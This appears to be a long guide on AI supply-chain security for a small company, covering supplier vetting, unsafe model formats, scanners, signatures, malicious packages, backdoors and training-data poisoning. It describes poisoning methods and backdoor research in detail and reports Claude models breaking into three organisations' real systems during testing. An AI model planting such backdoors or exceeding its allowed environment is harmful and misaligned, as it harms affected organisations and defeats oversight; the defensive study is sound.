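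A certificate for ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for managing information security, shows that an outside auditor has examined how the supplier identifies and handles its risks. The auditor does not test whether a model has a backdoor. Each certificate has a scope, and one that covers only a head office is of little use to a customer whose data is held in a data centre elsewhere. ETSI lists ISO/IEC 27001 only as useful background for EN 304 223, so a supplier may comply with EN 304 223 without the certificate, or hold the certificate and still fall short.

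Audit reports contain more detail. In a SOC 2 report, which is common among cloud companies, an auditor describes the supplier's controls and gives an opinion on them. A Type 1 report covers a single date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor checks whether the controls worked over a period, usually several months, and lists any exceptions. The exceptions are the part to read first. If the report lists, for example, three former employees who kept their logins, the customer can ask what the supplier has done about it.

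Test results are the most direct evidence, but only for the version and conditions tested. While Cathedral was attacking Anthropic's own software directly, a test of that software might have found nothing, even though attackers could have got in through business tools. A buyer should therefore ask what the testers were allowed to attack and whether that included connected services. For models, the buyer can run the tests itself.

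A small company might ask every supplier that holds personal data to complete a questionnaire, and ask the one or two that hold the most for an audit report. Even a good report leaves some risk, so it also matters what the supplier has agreed to do when something goes wrong.

### Contracts, fallbacks and review

New Zealand's NCSC and its partners advise customers to raise security early, before they commit to a supplier, and to put their requirements in the contract. Their examples include limits on using the customer's data for training, separate cloud residencies (keeping data in an agreed place), a right to audit, continuity of service and a clear division of responsibilities. Although the guidance is voluntary, the customer can enforce these terms once they are in the contract. For cloud services that help to deliver an AI system, ETSI recommends but does not require contracts that support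 compliance with its infrastructure provisions.

The agencies want suppliers to report incidents as soon as they discover them. The Mixpanel case suggests that the contract should also set a deadline for handing over the affected records, because a customer cannot tell whom to warn if it knows only that its supplier is investigating.

The division of responsibilities can fail without an attacker. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had reached the internet from, or while interacting with, a third party's test environment and then broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access. According to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), a misunderstanding between Anthropic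 and the evaluation partner had left the environment connected. The contract for such work should name who disconnects the environment from the internet and who checks that it is disconnected before each run.

A fallback can be a second supplier, an in-house substitute or a way to work without the service. It helps in an ordinary outage and lets the customer act quickly after a breach. OpenAI could drop Mixpanel because it could operate without that company's analytics. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic switched off the affected business software until the vendors confirmed that they had fixed it. A company that cannot take orders or answer customers without a supplier will be tempted to keep the connection open while it waits for news. The contract should also let the customer export its data in a usable form and require the supplier to delete its own copy afterwards.

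A yearly review of each supplier is a reasonable minimum, with an extra one after a breach, a change of owner or a significant new function. New functions are easy to miss. For example, if the vendor of a company's support-desk program adds an AI assistant, the vendor may start sending customers' messages to a model provider the company has never vetted.

### When the supplier is too large to answer

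Much of the procedure above depends on bargaining power that small buyers lack. A company of 40 people can send its questions to a large model provider, but it is unlikely to get a personal reply. Large providers sell on standard terms, and few would let a small customer audit them. The maker of a free open-weight model may owe its users nothing beyond the terms of the licence. ETSI acknowledges that some of its provisions for developers are "less applicable" to systems involving open-source models.

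Standard documentation solves part of the problem, because a provider can write it once for every customer. EN 304 223 requires outside developers to tell system operators where and how end-users' data will be used, accessed and stored. It also recommends that they provide documentation on the sources of training data, the model's limitations and the ways it may fail. A small buyer can read this without negotiating. But the provider must have adopted the standard, and it still decides how much to disclose.

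Buyers can also pool their assessments. Many customers can use the same audit report, and a small company can read CAISI's published evaluations for free. A trade association could test the support-desk programs its members use and share the results. A shared test cannot cover each member's settings, though, so a company still has to check who has access to its own account.

Governments and large companies can get more from suppliers through procurement rules, by refusing to buy from those that do not meet their requirements. Small customers benefit if the supplier then improves its product for everyone. For example, when OpenAI raised its requirements for vendors, other customers of the same vendors may have gained some protection for free. Small customers gain less when a supplier reserves the better terms for its largest customers.

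Threatening to switch gives a small buyer no leverage over a supplier with a million customers, which will hardly notice losing one. Switching does let the buyer stop relying on a supplier that has become unsafe, provided the buyer has already tested an alternative.

Together these replies answer the objection fairly well for large service vendors, but less well for makers of open-weight models. Bargaining power may also matter less than the objection assumes. OpenAI and Anthropic are much bigger customers than a 40-person company, yet suppliers exposed them both. Sending Mixpanel fewer personal details would have helped OpenAI most, and it did not require Mixpanel's cooperation. Small companies can also limit the personal details they send to suppliers.

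### The 40-person company's suppliers

The company's list, with the most dangerous failure at the top, might look like this:

| Supplier | What it holds or can change | What to obtain | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Support-desk vendor | The whole message archive and every new email | Audit report, no training on messages, breach notice within a day | Weekly export of messages, ordinary shared mailbox |
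| Server contractor | Administrator access to the archive and the model | Named staff, individual logins with a second factor | An employee who can run the server |
| Authors of software libraries | Code that runs next to the archive | Component list, history of security fixes | Last version that worked |
| Model maker | The original weights, but no customer data | Documentation, hashes, the company's own test results | Second model, already tested |
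| Server and graphics-card makers | Firmware and drivers | Signed updates, date when support ends | Staff write replies by hand |
| Website analytics firm | Visitors' browsing records | Confirmation that it receives no names or addresses | Remove it |

The top two suppliers, neither of which is an AI company, deserve a meeting and a careful reading of the contract. An hour or two with published documents may be enough for the graphics-card maker. The model maker ranks fourth because the company has kept the model away from anything it could damage. The model maker would rank higher if the model could issue refunds.

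The company's customers are also suppliers, because their messages become training data. The company cannot vet them with a questionnaire, and anyone with an email account can add text to the archive, so it will have to check the messages before using them for fine-tuning.

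## Checking models and software packages before using them

Even when a company has vetted a model's maker, the file on its server may differ from the one the maker published, or may be unsafe to open. NCSC and CISA advise treating imported weights as untrusted code, and this advice applies equally to the software packages that load and run the model. NIST gives high priority to verifying the integrity, provenance and security of everything a developer acquires, including easily overlooked parts such as configuration settings and adaptation layers (small sets of extra weights that adjust a model).

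### How opening a model can run commands

Most AI developers write in Python, which comes with a tool called pickle for saving almost any object to a file. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the object, and Python carries them out when someone opens the file. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some of these instructions can fetch nearly any Python function and run it. They are normally used to reassemble a model, but an attacker can use them to steal passwords or open a connection to the attacker's computer before anyone uses the model.

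Safetensors, a format that the model-sharing site Hugging Face released in 2022, stores weights without the instructions, so loading a file only copies numbers into memory. Independent auditors have examined the format, and Kellas and colleagues consider it secure. They also know of no dangerous operations in GGUF, a common format for running language models on ordinary computers.

A data-only format is not enough if the program that reads it makes too few checks. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (*On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*, 2025) studied Keras and Skops, two tools that describe a model in plain data and are advertised as loading models safely. They found six previously unknown flaws that let a malicious file run commands. In several cases, the file named a piece of software, and the loading program found and ran it without enough checks. The maintainers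 have fixed at least five of the flaws, but Google's security team told the researchers not to rely on Keras's "safe mode" for that level of protection.

A file of weights also needs software that defines how the weights are arranged. Standard libraries include the well-known designs, but the makers of unusual models often supply their own Python code. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) found 36,697 Hugging Face repositories with such code. The code runs only if the user turns on a setting to trust it, but then it has all the user's permissions, even if the weights are in the safetensors format. The 40-person company can avoid running such code by choosing a model that a standard library supports and leaving the setting off.

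Newer models use pickle less. In March 2025, 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories with at least 1,000 monthly downloads contained a pickle file, according to Kellas and colleagues. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) found pickle in 9.3% of similarly popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026. Comparing the two figures exaggerates the decline because the second study excluded older models and used stricter criteria to identify pickle files. Developers who fine-tune a model sometimes publish their training settings in an extra pickle file next to safe weights. Users don't need that file and should not download it.

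NIST only suggests that developers "consider" safer formats, and gives the task low priority. That priority seems too low, because choosing safetensors rules out the pickle attack and takes no extra work when the maker already offers the model in that format.

### From download to internal store

A careful developer puts each new model through a series of checks before anyone else in the organisation can use it.

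| Step | What it shows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fetch from the maker's own account | The file came from the intended place | Someone may have taken over the account |
| Pin the exact version | Later changes cannot arrive unnoticed | The pinned version may already be bad |
| Compare the hash | Nobody has altered the file since someone made the hash | Whether the file was safe at that point |
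| Verify the signature | The holder of a particular key or account vouched for the files | Whether the signer was honest and careful |
| Scan | The scanner recognised nothing dangerous | New kinds of attack, and anything in the weights |
| Load in isolation | Loading did no visible harm | Code that waits before it acts |
| Re-run evaluations | The model does well on these tests | Its response to inputs nobody tried |
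| Admit to an internal store | Everyone uses the copy that passed | A file admitted by mistake reaches everyone |

Companies most often fail at the first step through carelessness. Siddiq and colleagues describe an attacker who copies a popular model, adds malicious code and uploads the result as an improved version. To avoid such copies, the company should follow the link on the maker's own website instead of searching the hub by name. Pinning a specific version protects the company if someone later hijacks the maker's account. Hugging Face keeps every version of a repository under a separate identifier, and a program that does not specify one fetches the latest. If the company pins the version from February and an attacker replaces the model in March, its servers still get the February files.

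An engineer checks a hash by running a small program over the downloaded file and comparing the result with the hash the maker published. But an attacker who can replace a file on a web page can usually replace the hash printed beside it. ETSI expects published hashes to let recipients verify the "authenticity" of components, which works only if recipients get the hash through a channel the attacker does not control. NCSC and CISA tell developers to compute hashes as soon as they finish training, because if someone alters a file before it is hashed, the hash will match the altered file.

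### Signatures and build records

A digital signature links a model's files to a signer, who creates it with a private key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. In the format published by the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, the signature covers a list of hashes for all the model's files. The signature is in a separate file, so nobody has to repackage the model to add or check it (OpenSSF, 2025).

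Signers can use their own keys or Sigstore, an open-source signing system. With Sigstore, a developer logs in with an existing account and signs with a temporary key, and a public log records the event, as *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026) describes. Whoever checks the signature has to specify the expected signer, because otherwise an attacker's own valid signature would pass. The sample commands in Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* include the expected signer.

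A valid signature also provides little information about what happened before signing. Google (2025) states that signing lets users trust a model if the computers that trained it are trustworthy. A maker can sign a model without knowing that someone poisoned its training data.

Model hubs have only begun to adopt signing. NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) also names Kaggle, Google's hub, as an adopter, but describes an experiment in which the hub signed models automatically as their authors uploaded them. Siddiq and colleagues list scans, warnings and badges on Hugging Face. The badges confirm an organisation's identity, but do not mean that anyone has audited its models. Even where signatures exist, users have to check them by hand, according to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026). For many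 open-weight models, the 40-person company will probably have to rely on a hash instead of a signature.

A signature protects only the files it covers. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack through the templates and configuration files around a model. Developers often change these files after the weights are signed. Signing and checking the whole package would prevent the attack, but few open hubs do this.

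Many users also run a different file from the one the maker signed. Volunteers publish versions of open-weight models compressed to about a quarter of the size by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer digits. *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (Liu and Tsai, 2026) examined 198 of the most popular repositories of quantised models to see whether an outsider could repeat the conversion and get an identical file. None recorded enough information to do this, partly because the GGUF file format has no field for the computer set-up that produced the file.

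The problem is mostly incomplete record-keeping. In a trial on four of the repositories, Liu and Tsai reproduced seven of eight files exactly after working out two settings that the publishers had left out. If the company needs a smaller model, it can download the maker's original and quantise it itself, so that it doesn't have to trust a volunteer's conversion.

NCSC and CISA also recommend Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts (SLSA), a framework for recording how someone built a piece of software. The record names the build system and lists its instructions, its settings and the hashes of the ingredients. The build levels describe how hard the record is to fake:

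- At **level 1**, a record exists, but it may be incomplete and is easy to forge.
- At **level 2**, a hosted build service creates and signs the record.
- At **level 3**, the service also isolates each build from the others and keeps the signing key out of reach of the build's own instructions.

A SLSA level 3 record is good evidence that a package came from the stated source code, but it does not show that the code is safe. SLSA also fits models less well than ordinary software. NIST points out that a model's weights take their final form only during training, when developers cannot track everything that influences them. A training record can identify the dataset, but someone still has to check the dataset's contents.

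### What scanners find and miss

Malicious models turn up on public hubs. Digregorio and colleagues report that by April 2025 the security firm Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and flagged unsafe or suspicious content in 51,700 models. These flags are warnings, not confirmed attacks. Digregorio and colleagues also cite research that found 91 malicious models on the site in three months. Qin and colleagues inspected 706 popular pickle files, including 21 that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe", and found nothing malicious. They did not inspect the roughly 3,000 files labelled "caution" in the same way. A company that downloads a well-known model from its maker is unlikely to get malware, but the risk is probably higher for engineers who try out obscure models.

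A scanner reads a file's instructions without running them and looks for functions an attacker might use. Qin and colleagues tested three existing scanners and their own tool, DITTO, on 959 harmless files and 92 malicious ones.

| Scanner | Files it could scan | Harmless files flagged | Malicious files missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79% | 4.9% | 8.4% |
| PickleScan | 98% | 28.7% | 0% |
| Fickling | 99% | 99.5% | 1.2% |
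| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% |

The error rates leave out files that a scanner could not process. The test set included seven malicious files with unusual packaging that none of the three older scanners could read, so PickleScan's perfect score excludes them. A developer should reject any file that the scanner cannot read.

The older scanners flag functions mainly by name, although the same function can rebuild a legitimate model or start an attack. DITTO identifies how the file would use each function, then uses a language model to assess whether that use looks malicious. DITTO performed much better than the older scanners, but Qin and colleagues designed both the tool and the test, and the result depends heavily on which language model is used. When they switched to GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. In the earlier test by Kellas and colleagues, ModelScan missed 9 of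 84 malicious models and a scanner called ModelTracer missed 40.

A restricted loader runs only functions on an approved list. PyTorch, a widely used AI library, has used one by default since version 2.6. In the test by Kellas and colleagues, that loader blocked all 84 malicious models but also rejected 95 of 252 harmless ones. Their own loader, which creates a separate list for each library, blocked the same attacks and rejected 51 of the harmless models.

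Refusals like these tempt people to switch the protection off. The developers of flair, a text-analysis library, disabled it in their code because their models would not load otherwise. Anyone who uses flair to open a model loses the protection, perhaps without knowing it. This is a good reason to follow NCSC and CISA's advice to check, before adopting a library, whether it has controls against untrusted models that run code.

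### Loading, testing and storing the model

Because scanners miss things, an engineer should first load the model in a sandbox, an isolated computer or virtual machine with no network connection, passwords or customer data. The engineer watches for attempts to reach other files or the internet, and wipes the machine afterwards. Any malware that got past the scanner then can't steal sensitive data or send anything out. Siddiq and colleagues found that none of the five hubs they studied provides a full sandbox for custom code, so the company has to set one up.

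The sandbox also makes a pickle model easier to accept, because the engineer can load it there, save the weights in safetensors format and take out only the new file, without the original's instructions. But custom code that does nothing suspicious in a test may still be harmful, because malware can stay inactive until a certain date or until it has a network connection.

The evaluations that ETSI requires can also reveal a problem with the download. If the model scores far below its maker's published results, the company may have the wrong version or a damaged file. The company should test the exact file it will deploy, since quantisation changes the weights and can change the answers.

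For a company of 40 people, a folder that only one or two people can write to is an adequate internal store. It should hold the model, its hash and the test results. Servers should load models only from this folder and check each model against its recorded hash every time. NIST recommends scanning models frequently, which makes sense for stored copies because an updated scanner may detect an attack that an earlier version missed.

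### Packages that turn malicious

The model is a single download, but the software that runs it may need a hundred packages or more. Engineers don't choose most of these themselves, because packages depend on other packages, which are installed with them. Installing a package can run its code immediately, and packages change much more often than models. ETSI requires "secure software supply chain processes" for AI development but does not specify them.

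In September 2025 a worm known as Shai-Hulud spread through npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. It searched infected computers for passwords and access keys. It used any npm publishing keys it found to release infected versions of the victim's own packages. CISA counted more than 500 compromised packages, and a second wave followed in November.

An attack in March 2026 hit AI developers more directly. Attackers published two malicious versions of LiteLLM, a library for sending requests to many AI providers, on the Python registry PyPI. Both versions stole passwords and cloud keys, and the malicious code in one ran every time Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. PyPI removed them within hours. LiteLLM's maintainers believed the attackers had got in through Trivy, a security scanner in their build system that had itself been compromised.

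Fetching from the right source and comparing hashes would not have stopped either attack. The infected packages were on the genuine registries under their usual names, and the registries' hashes matched the infected files. Build records could have helped against the LiteLLM attack, because the malicious versions had no matching release in the project's public code.

Pinning would have protected developers who had already fixed their versions and did not update during the attack. Waiting a week or so before installing new releases adds protection, since other people usually discover a malicious package within days. The wait also delays urgent security fixes, so someone has to be able to approve those early. Engineers should also install packages on machines that hold as few passwords and keys as possible.

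AI coding assistants add another risk by recommending packages that do not exist. An attacker can register the invented name and wait for someone to install it. Spracklen and colleagues (2025), in *We Have a Package for You!*, had 16 models write 576,000 pieces of code. At least 5.2% of the packages that commercial models recommended did not exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. When the researchers repeated a sample of the requests ten times, 43% of the invented names appeared every time, which makes it practical for attackers to predict them.

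Spracklen and colleagues tested models that are now old, and newer ones may invent fewer package names. But many coding assistants can now install packages themselves, so a person may never see the name. Checking a hash or signature doesn't help, because the attacker is the package's real author. The company can require an employee to approve each package that is new to it, after checking how old the package is, who maintains it and whether other projects use it. An assistant should be able to install only packages that have passed this check.

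### Backdoors in the weights

A scanner finds malware by looking for instructions, but a backdoor from poisoned training data adds none. The backdoor consists of slightly different values among billions of weights, none of them suspicious by itself. A model with a backdoor can therefore arrive in a clean safetensors file with a matching hash and a valid signature, and it will also pass ordinary evaluations.

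NIST nevertheless recommends scanning all AI models for backdoors as a high-priority task, without naming a method. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Microsoft, describes a scanner with one of the better recent results. Models tend to memorise the poisoned examples that created a backdoor, so the scanner gets a model to repeat fragments of its training data, then checks which fragments make the model behave abnormally. The scanner found the backdoor in 36 of 41 models that the researchers had trained to give one fixed reply to a trigger, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

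This is real progress, and the method suits open-weight models because it needs access to the weights. But a backdoor that produces a fixed reply is one of the easier kinds to recognise, and an attacker who knows how the scanner works could try to keep the model from memorising the trigger. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, for some simple kinds of model, an attacker can plant a backdoor that no practical test will find, even with full access to the weights. The proof relies on standard cryptographic assumptions and does not cover today's language models, but it suggests that no scanner is likely to catch every backdoor.

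Fine-tuning does not reliably remove backdoors from a model. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) planted backdoors in language models and found that further safety training often failed to remove them. The 40-person company should therefore assume that a backdoor in the original model could survive fine-tuning on its support archive.

How much this matters depends on what the model does. In the company's drafting tool, a backdoor might insert a false promise or a malicious link into a reply, and the employee who reads the draft has a good chance of noticing. A backdoor in a coding model could add a security flaw that a reviewer could easily miss.

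## Collecting, checking and recording training data

Backdoors are so hard to find in a trained model's weights that it is better to keep poisoned examples out of the training data. The 40-person company can't inspect the text its model was originally trained on, but it can check its own 200,000 support messages before fine-tuning the model on them.

### Where data can change before training

Several parties usually handle training data. Someone publishes it, a collector lists or copies it, and a developer downloads it. People or programs label it, and it is then stored until a training run. After releasing the model, the developer may add users' ratings and corrections to the data and train again.

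| Stage | What an attacker can do | What helps |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Edit a public page or post a comment on it | Prefer sources with known authors, wait before using new text |
| Between indexing and download | Take over a web address that the dataset lists | Compare each file with a hash made at indexing |
| Labelling | Give examples the wrong label | Have two people label the same sample |
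| Storage | Alter files that have already passed the checks | Signed versions, read-only copies |
| User feedback | Send in ratings or messages for the model to learn from | Limit each user's share, repeat the checks |

An attacker might relabel thousands of spam emails as legitimate. According to the survey *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), this kind of attack makes a model worse overall. Unlike a backdoor, it may therefore show up in an accuracy test.

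NIST maintains a standard vocabulary for these attacks. Its draft *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026) sorts them by type of learning, stage of the life cycle, and the attacker's goals, abilities and knowledge. The draft, released on 9 November 2026, focuses on attacks against agents and is open for comment until 18 December. The latest final edition is from March 2025, but EN 304 223 still refers readers to the 2023 edition.

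### Getting poison into web data

Most early research on poisoning assumed that the attacker could already alter the training set. *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) identifies two ways an outsider could gain that access.

Some image datasets are only lists of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures separately. When the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, anyone can buy it and put up different pictures. For $60, an attacker could have controlled about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million images in LAION-400M, or 0.01%. Across ten datasets, $1,000 would have bought control of between 0.02% and 0.79% of the images. Older lists were easier to poison because more of their domains had expired.

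The other method is to tamper with data just before it is copied. Wikipedia regularly publishes copies of its articles and makes them in a predictable order, so an attacker can work out when to edit an article. The edit stays in the published copy even if volunteers undo it on the site minutes later. NSA, CISA and FBI's *AI Data Security* (2025) cites an estimate that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

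A hash for every listed file stops the domain attack, and the maintainers of six of the ten datasets adopted this defence after Carlini and colleagues contacted them. But checking hashes also rejects harmless changes, so if a website shrinks its pictures to load faster, the developer loses them. For Wikipedia, the researchers recommended visiting articles in random order, or delaying publication until moderators have had time to react. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset at the time.

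In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) studied poisoning through website comment sections, which requires no purchase. They inserted comments into saved copies of web pages and ran the pages through the filters used for Dolma 3, an open training dataset. Of 181,857 pages, 3.4% had a comment section. Text extraction kept 72% of the planted comments, and 5.5% of the pages with those comments passed the filters. Multiplying the three figures gives a 0.13% chance that an attempt on a random page ends up in the training data.

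At that rate, an attacker has to try about 190,000 pages to get 250 poisoned documents. This is impractical by hand but feasible for a program that posts automatically. The estimate is rough because other developers filter differently and some websites block automated posting in ways that a saved page does not show.

### Why 250 documents matter

The figure of 250 comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The aim was to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

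The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on every model size tested, although the largest models were trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words), so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. The 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens, so the poisoned documents made up 0.00016% of its training data, or about one token in 620,000. The same documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data.

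Earlier experiments had poisoned a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%, which for the largest model would take about 155,000 documents of this length. A larger dataset would protect developers if attackers needed a fixed share, but not if they need only a fixed number of documents, and it gives attackers more places to plant their text. Needing only a fixed number would also make percentages misleading in a risk assessment. A developer who can vouch for 99.99% of 260 billion tokens still has 26 million unchecked ones, about 60 times as many as this attack needed.

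The study also covers a case similar to the 40-person company's. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to obey harmful requests when a trigger was present. Success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and varying the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. So the company should not assume that its 200,000 messages would make a few hundred poisoned ones harmless.

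This result is limited because producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and because the researchers did not test whether that backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a separate experiment, they planted a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and further training on clean data slowly weakened the backdoor.

### What the other experiments add

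A poisoned model can do harm without a trigger. In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber, Yang and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in The Pile, a popular training dataset, with medical misinformation. More than 7% of the resulting model's answers were harmful, yet the poisoned models did about as well as clean ones on five medical benchmarks. Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on a model trained on 2 trillion tokens would take 40,000 articles, 160 times as many documents as in the gibberish attack, and that an attacker could generate them for under $100.

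The proposed defence checks the model's answers against a database of known medical relationships, and it caught 91.9% of the harmful content. Because it works after training, it does not require finding the poisoned data first. But it only works in fields where someone has already recorded the correct facts.

Experiments from 2026 confirm that small amounts of poison can do damage, but also show that 250 is not a general threshold. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poisoned. The backdoor survived further training, on only clean data, that turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking folder name, the largest agent issued the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of test requests,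 compared with 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string of characters.

Hu and colleagues also tested the rare trigger with 2,500 short poisoned documents, or roughly 500,000 tokens. This is slightly more poisoned text than in the 250-document attack, but the agent issued the command on only 1.4% of requests. They ran this test only once, so the exact figure means little, but the result suggests that attacks useful to an attacker need more poisoned text than attacks that only make a model produce gibberish.

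The studies' results differ on whether later training removes the effects of poisoning. In a second experiment, Graf and colleagues poisoned models to favour one brand over its rival. Poisoning 0.1% of the data raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's preference for the brand by 19 percentage points, but fine-tuning on clean data cut the effect to under 3 points. Larger models kept less of the effect, whereas in the agent experiment they were more vulnerable. One likely explanation is that a general preference affects many ordinary answers, so ordinary training tends to correct it. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, so training on clean data does little to remove it.

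For some attacks, the share of poisoned data does matter. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, found that models became worse at predicting clean text as the poisoned share grew. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, studied a subtler attack. They told one model to love a target, such as the United Kingdom, while writing short answers to general questions, and then deleted every answer that seemed to refer to the target. Other models fine-tuned on the remaining answers still came to favour it. Using 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as using 4,000 out of 10,000, the same 40% share.

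| Attacker's aim | What success mainly depends on | Study |
|---|---|---|
| Gibberish or forbidden answers after a trigger | Number of poisoned examples | Souly and colleagues |
| Running a command after a trigger | Amount of poison, type of trigger, model size | Hu and colleagues |
| A hidden preference, passed on through another model's answers | Share of the data | Draganov and colleagues |
| Worse performance in general | Share of the data | Halder and colleagues |

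A developer that takes a little data from many strangers should therefore worry most about backdoors. A developer that buys its fine-tuning dataset from one supplier also has to worry about hidden preferences, because that supplier can poison the whole dataset.

### What the guidance asks for

Provision 5.2.1-4.1 of EN 304 223 requires everyone who builds a model, runs it or controls its data to check and sanitise what goes into it, and to do so again whenever they revise the model because of user feedback or continuous learning. ETSI defines sanitisation as cleaning and validating data to remove errors, inconsistencies and malicious content. The duty depends on each party's access to the data, but ETSI does not list the checks or say how thorough they must be. A developer that only deleted duplicates and scanned for malware could plausibly claim to comply.

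The requirement to repeat the checks is the most useful part, because a team may clean its first dataset carefully and then automatically add ratings and corrections to later versions. ETSI also requires developers that offer an API to outside customers to apply controls against attacks made through it. It gives limiting the rate of requests as an example, partly because this makes it harder to poison a model quickly.

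The May 2025 guidance by NSA, CISA and FBI, written with agencies from Australia, New Zealand and the UK, is much more specific. According to CISA's *New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released* (2025), its intended readers include defence contractors, federal agencies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its main measures fit together as follows:

1. The collector publishes a hash for each item, and the developer discards any download that does not match.
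2. The developer signs the dataset on arrival. Anyone who changes it later signs the new version, so others can see who made the change.
3. A ledger records every change. People can add entries but cannot alter or delete old ones.
4. A program checks the database's certificate before each training run. If the check fails, the developer stops the run and audits the whole database.

The agencies also recommend encryption, strict access controls and storage that meets FIPS 140-3, a US standard for encryption modules. Certified storage is probably excessive for a company of 40 people. Such a company would get most of the benefit from a read-only copy, a list of hashes and a log that no engineer can rewrite alone.

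These measures protect data only after someone has accepted it, so they don't help if a message was already poisoned when it arrived. NSA, CISA and FBI therefore also tell developers to sanitise data before every training run and to look for statistically unusual examples. They suggest that developers of web-crawled datasets trust an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites. They advise against using web-crawled data if an organisation cannot do the necessary checks. A small company can follow that advice for its fine-tuning data, but hardly for the model it fine-tunes, since developers of large language models rely heavily on web text.

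The agencies recommend adding clean data to outnumber a few poisoned examples, so that the model "forgets" them. Five months later, the 250-document study found that extra clean data barely helped against simple backdoors, although it may still help against attacks that depend on what share of the training data is poisoned.

They also suggest that a gradual change in a model's performance usually comes from changing inputs, while an abrupt change points to an attack. Monitoring performance can reveal a crude attack, but a backdoor does not affect performance until someone uses its trigger.

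The agencies urge developers to have dataset and model suppliers certify that their data contains nothing known to be compromised. They also ask for a description of the supplier's filters and test results for those filters, which is more informative because a supplier that has never checked its data can honestly sign the certificate.

### How a record helps to trace an attack

ETSI provision 5.2.4-2 requires a record of public training data, including how the model uses it, because "discovery of poisoned data is likely to occur after training (if at all)". For the same reason, provision 5.2.4-2.1 recommends noting each source's address and time of collection.

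Suppose a web forum announces that an intruder altered its posts between 3 and 9 May. A developer searches its own data collection records for the forum's address. If there are no entries, the attack did not reach the developer's data directly. If the developer collected the pages on 20 April, its copies predate the attack. If it collected them on 5 May, the copies are suspect, and the developer has to find every dataset that includes them and every model trained on those datasets.

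For that last step, the developer needs a record of which dataset version contains each page and which training run used each version, as well as the address and time. The audit trail for datasets and models that ETSI requires in provision 5.1.2-3 can provide this record if the developer designs it for this search. A saved copy of each page, or at least a hash, is also useful. Without one, the developer can't tell which pages the intruder had changed and has to treat everything it collected from the forum that week as suspect.

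The date a developer downloads data can also differ from the date the data was captured, so the developer should record both. A developer that downloads a copy of Wikipedia on 20 May may get articles as they stood on 1 May. If an attacker edited an article just before the capture, the copy would contain that edit even if volunteers had restored the live page weeks before the download.

Records of training data help only after someone has discovered and reported poisoned pages. The developer can then remove a few hundred pages and keep the rest of the dataset. The records don't prevent an attack, because the developer records a poisoned page in the same way as a clean one.

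### Filtering, removing duplicates, waiting and retraining

| Measure | Main cost | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Computing time, some good data lost | Poison that reads like ordinary text |
| Removing duplicates | Low | Poison worded differently each time |
| Holding new data back | The model learns from older data | Attacks that nobody notices during the wait |
| Retraining from clean data | Another training run | Poison that nobody has identified |

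Filters can remove a lot of poisoned data even if they aren't designed to detect it. The ones that Graf and colleagues tested rejected about 94% of pages with planted comments, but also about 93% of pages with genuine ones, because they filtered on overall page quality and did not detect the attack. An attacker can make up for such losses by planting more. For example, if a filter catches 90% of 2,500 poisoned documents, 250 remain.

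Filtering can fail even when the filter has a full description of the attack. Draganov and colleagues gave a language model such a description and had it remove suspicious examples. They also had a model paraphrase every answer in the dataset. Neither defence reliably stopped the attack, nor did any of the nine others they tried on the data. Some of their tests on the finished model did reveal that something was wrong. Rewriting works better against crude poisoning. When Graf and colleagues rewrote their poisoned texts, the gibberish disappeared but about two-thirds of the false claims survived.

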